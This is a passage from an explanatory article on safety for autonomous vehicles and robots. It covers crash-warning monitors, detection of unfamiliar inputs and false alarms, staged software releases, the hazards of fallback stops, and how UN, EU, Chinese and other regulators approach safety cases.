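Other monitors check for signs that a crash is near. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two such signs on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The signs were the distance to the vehicle ahead and *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would collide if neither changed course or speed.

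Each sign received a score for how well it separated crashes from normal driving, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Distance scored 0.883, which means that for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, distance would indicate more danger in the crash about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

The detection rate also depends on how sensitive the alarm is, so these scores alone do not determine it. The last two columns below give rough detection rates converted from the scores, assuming that the readings for crashes and for normal driving follow bell curves of equal width.

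| Warning sign | Measured score | Crashes detected with false alarms in 5% of normal stretches | Crashes detected with false alarms in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the vehicle ahead | 0.883 | About 52% | About 26% |
| Time to collision | 0.832 | About 39% | About 17% |

On this assumption, even the better sign would miss almost half of the crashes and raise a false alarm in one in 20 normal stretches. A real monitor could do better by combining several signs, but either sign alone seems more useful for finding recordings for engineers to study than for deciding when to brake.

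### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also compare the robot's sensor data with its training data and raise an alarm when the two differ too much. If the courier's recogniser was trained on pictures of tarmac, grass and concrete, a snowy verge might differ enough to trigger a warning. The courier could then slow down before its wheels left the road, an advantage over a monitor that reacts only when they slip.

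However, the method detects unfamiliarity rather than danger. A new advertisement on a bus may set off the alarm although the courier can drive past it safely, while a dangerous snowy verge may go undetected because it resembles pale concrete. The method also cannot detect a dangerous interaction between familiar road users, such as a cyclist and a courier that both swerve towards the same gap.

False alarms are a particular problem because most driving is ordinary. Suppose 300 couriers each drive for ten hours a day, or 180,000 minutes in total, and ten of those minutes contain a dangerous and unfamiliar circumstance. A detector that catches 80% of those ten and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary minutes will give eight useful warnings and about 1,800 false ones. If each alarm led to a request for human help, the remote staff would receive about three requests a minute, and fewer than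 one in 200 would concern a real danger. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to approve requests without looking closely.

A false alarm can also cause an accident, as the false collision reports did for the simulated drone in the mine. Testers therefore need to check how the robot behaves after a false alarm as well as whether it responds to a correct one.

### Narrower limits and staged release

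When a team doesn't know how its robot will cope with a condition, it can keep the robot away from that condition. Waymo did this when it restricted its cars on flood-prone roads and freeways. A simple limit for the courier would be to stay indoors whenever there is snow on the ground.

A speed limit that depends on the surface would restrict the courier less. On packed snow, it can stop from 20 km/h in about 8 metres, the distance its requirements allow from 30 km/h on dry tarmac. The draft UN guidance allows for such links. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed wording to make clear that one operating condition may depend on the value of another.

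Any such limit requires the robot or its supervisor to know when the condition applies. A weather forecast can predict snowfall, but applying a rule about snow on the ground requires a way to detect that snow.

*Staged release* limits the harm from unforeseen problems. The team gives a new robot or software version to a small part of the fleet, watches it for a while and then expands the release. Suppose a fault in an update causes a dangerous event once every 5,000 miles, and each courier drives 50 miles a day. After the first event, engineers need three days to find the cause and withdraw the update. In that time, the fault will cause about 0.3 more events if ten couriers have the update, and about nine if all 300 have it.

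A short trial may miss problems. The ten couriers would drive 5,000 miles in ten days, with about a 37% chance of never encountering the dangerous event. A trial in July would also provide little evidence of how they handle snow, and ten couriers won't overload the remote staff as 300 can. The team should keep monitoring for new kinds of problems each time it expands the fleet.

How regulators treat updates will affect this protection. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's internal procedures, partly to avoid requiring a new approval whenever a model changes. This would make repairs faster, but the approval authority would depend on those procedures to catch updates that introduce faults, such as the Waymo update that introduced a fault in handling school buses.

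### When a safe stop is unsafe

Many of these protections end with the robot stopping. The term for this in the UN rules is a fallback to a *mitigated risk condition*, which fits because stopping can reduce one risk while creating another.

Suppose the courier detects a fault and stops in its lane just beyond a bend, where drivers can see it from only 40 metres away. A driver at 50 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 35 metres to stop on dry tarmac, and so stops just in time. On a wet road with little more than half the grip, the driver needs about 45 metres and hits the courier.

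Moving out of the way can be worse than staying stopped. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which was then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). It should have stayed where it was, but a car that has stopped on a railway crossing needs to move off it, so a robot that always responds in the same way will be wrong in one of these situations.

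A stop that is safe for one robot may also cause trouble when hundreds stop at once, as the blackout in San Francisco showed. A drone that stops must either hover until its battery runs down or land on whatever is below.

In July 2026, the UN working group removed provisions on where the vehicle stops from its draft guidance on failed fallbacks. It agreed to return later to cases in which the stopping place may have contributed to a collision. In September, Canada proposed that manufacturers describe where the vehicle could come to rest, such as in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space, and that the driving system be required to select one of these positions as well as try to reach it.

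China's new national standard is more specific about the manoeuvre. It covers vehicles that drive themselves under stated conditions, and some of these vehicles need a person ready to take over. If that person does not respond, the vehicle must be able to change lanes on its way to a stop, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

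### Few pass marks, and lessons from real roads

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the UN forum in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. One objection is that manufacturers largely decide how they are assessed, since each chooses the scenarios, argues that they are sufficient and explains how it defines a competent and careful driver. Two authorities could also reach different decisions on similar evidence.

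The British government has found a related weakness in Regulation 185. Some of its requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, and some of its assessments have no matching requirement.

Regulators defend safety cases by pointing to the complexity of the technology. The European Commission gives this reason in its rules for approving fully automated vehicles, updated in March 2026. It keeps tests but says that manufacturers' documentation must supplement them, because the vehicle has to be free of unreasonable risk in all relevant scenarios throughout its life. Industry groups add that safety cases leave room for innovation.

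The earlier evidence on coverage partly supports these regulators. If a rule contained 200 fixed tests, manufacturers would make sure that their cars passed them, but the results would show little about how the cars would handle a hazard that was not on the list, such as a flooded fast road. A regulator can still require minimum tests for known hazards, such as closed lanes, stopped school buses and police signals, alongside a safety case. China's representative said in January 2026 that its national rules would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. A short list of compulsory tests would still miss unforeseen circumstances, but it would save each manufacturer from having to identify the known hazards again.

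A harder objection to relying on monitoring is that when a dangerous circumstance is first discovered in service, passengers and passers-by have already been exposed to it, and most of them never agreed to take part in a test. Near misses can give earlier warning, which is one reason for the Commission's work on signs that precede a crash.

SAE, an association of engineers, proposed guidance that would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity. This threshold for action would prevent alarm over trivial faults. But a new hazard has usually happened only once when someone first notices it, so an assessor who waits to estimate its frequency may have to wait for more incidents.

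However much manufacturers test, they still need to learn from vehicles in service, because some circumstances will appear only there. Regulators can control how many people are exposed to risk while manufacturers learn. Staged release, narrow operating limits and a duty to withdraw vehicles quickly all help limit this exposure.

Several changes under discussion would address failures that robotaxis have already had. The European Commission has proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Britain has suggested possible requirements for how a vehicle should behave when expected remote support does not arrive. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its draft proposals.

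In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include chapters on roadworks, emergency responders and remote assistance. It plans to accept comments until the end of July 2027.

### Robots that are not cars

Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. A courier robot built as a small road vehicle might fall within it, but one that travels on the pavement would not, nor would a drone or a factory arm.

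Factory robots have their own safety standard, ISO 10218, revised in 2025. It relies heavily on measures such as fences, speed limits and sensors that stop the arm when somebody comes close. These can protect a worker whose behaviour nobody predicted, provided that the sensors detect the worker and the arm stops in time. In Europe, drone operators must assess the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft before an aviation authority will authorise a riskier flight.

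SACE applies to all of these robots, but it is guidance that developers can decline to follow. The developer of a pavement courier could still borrow the main parts of the UN approach: a safety case that an outsider reviews, tests beyond the intended operating limits, and reports of near misses. The developer would have to adapt the details. For example, a pavement robot can usually stop without being struck from behind, but if it stops across a dropped kerb, a wheelchair user may have to go into the road.
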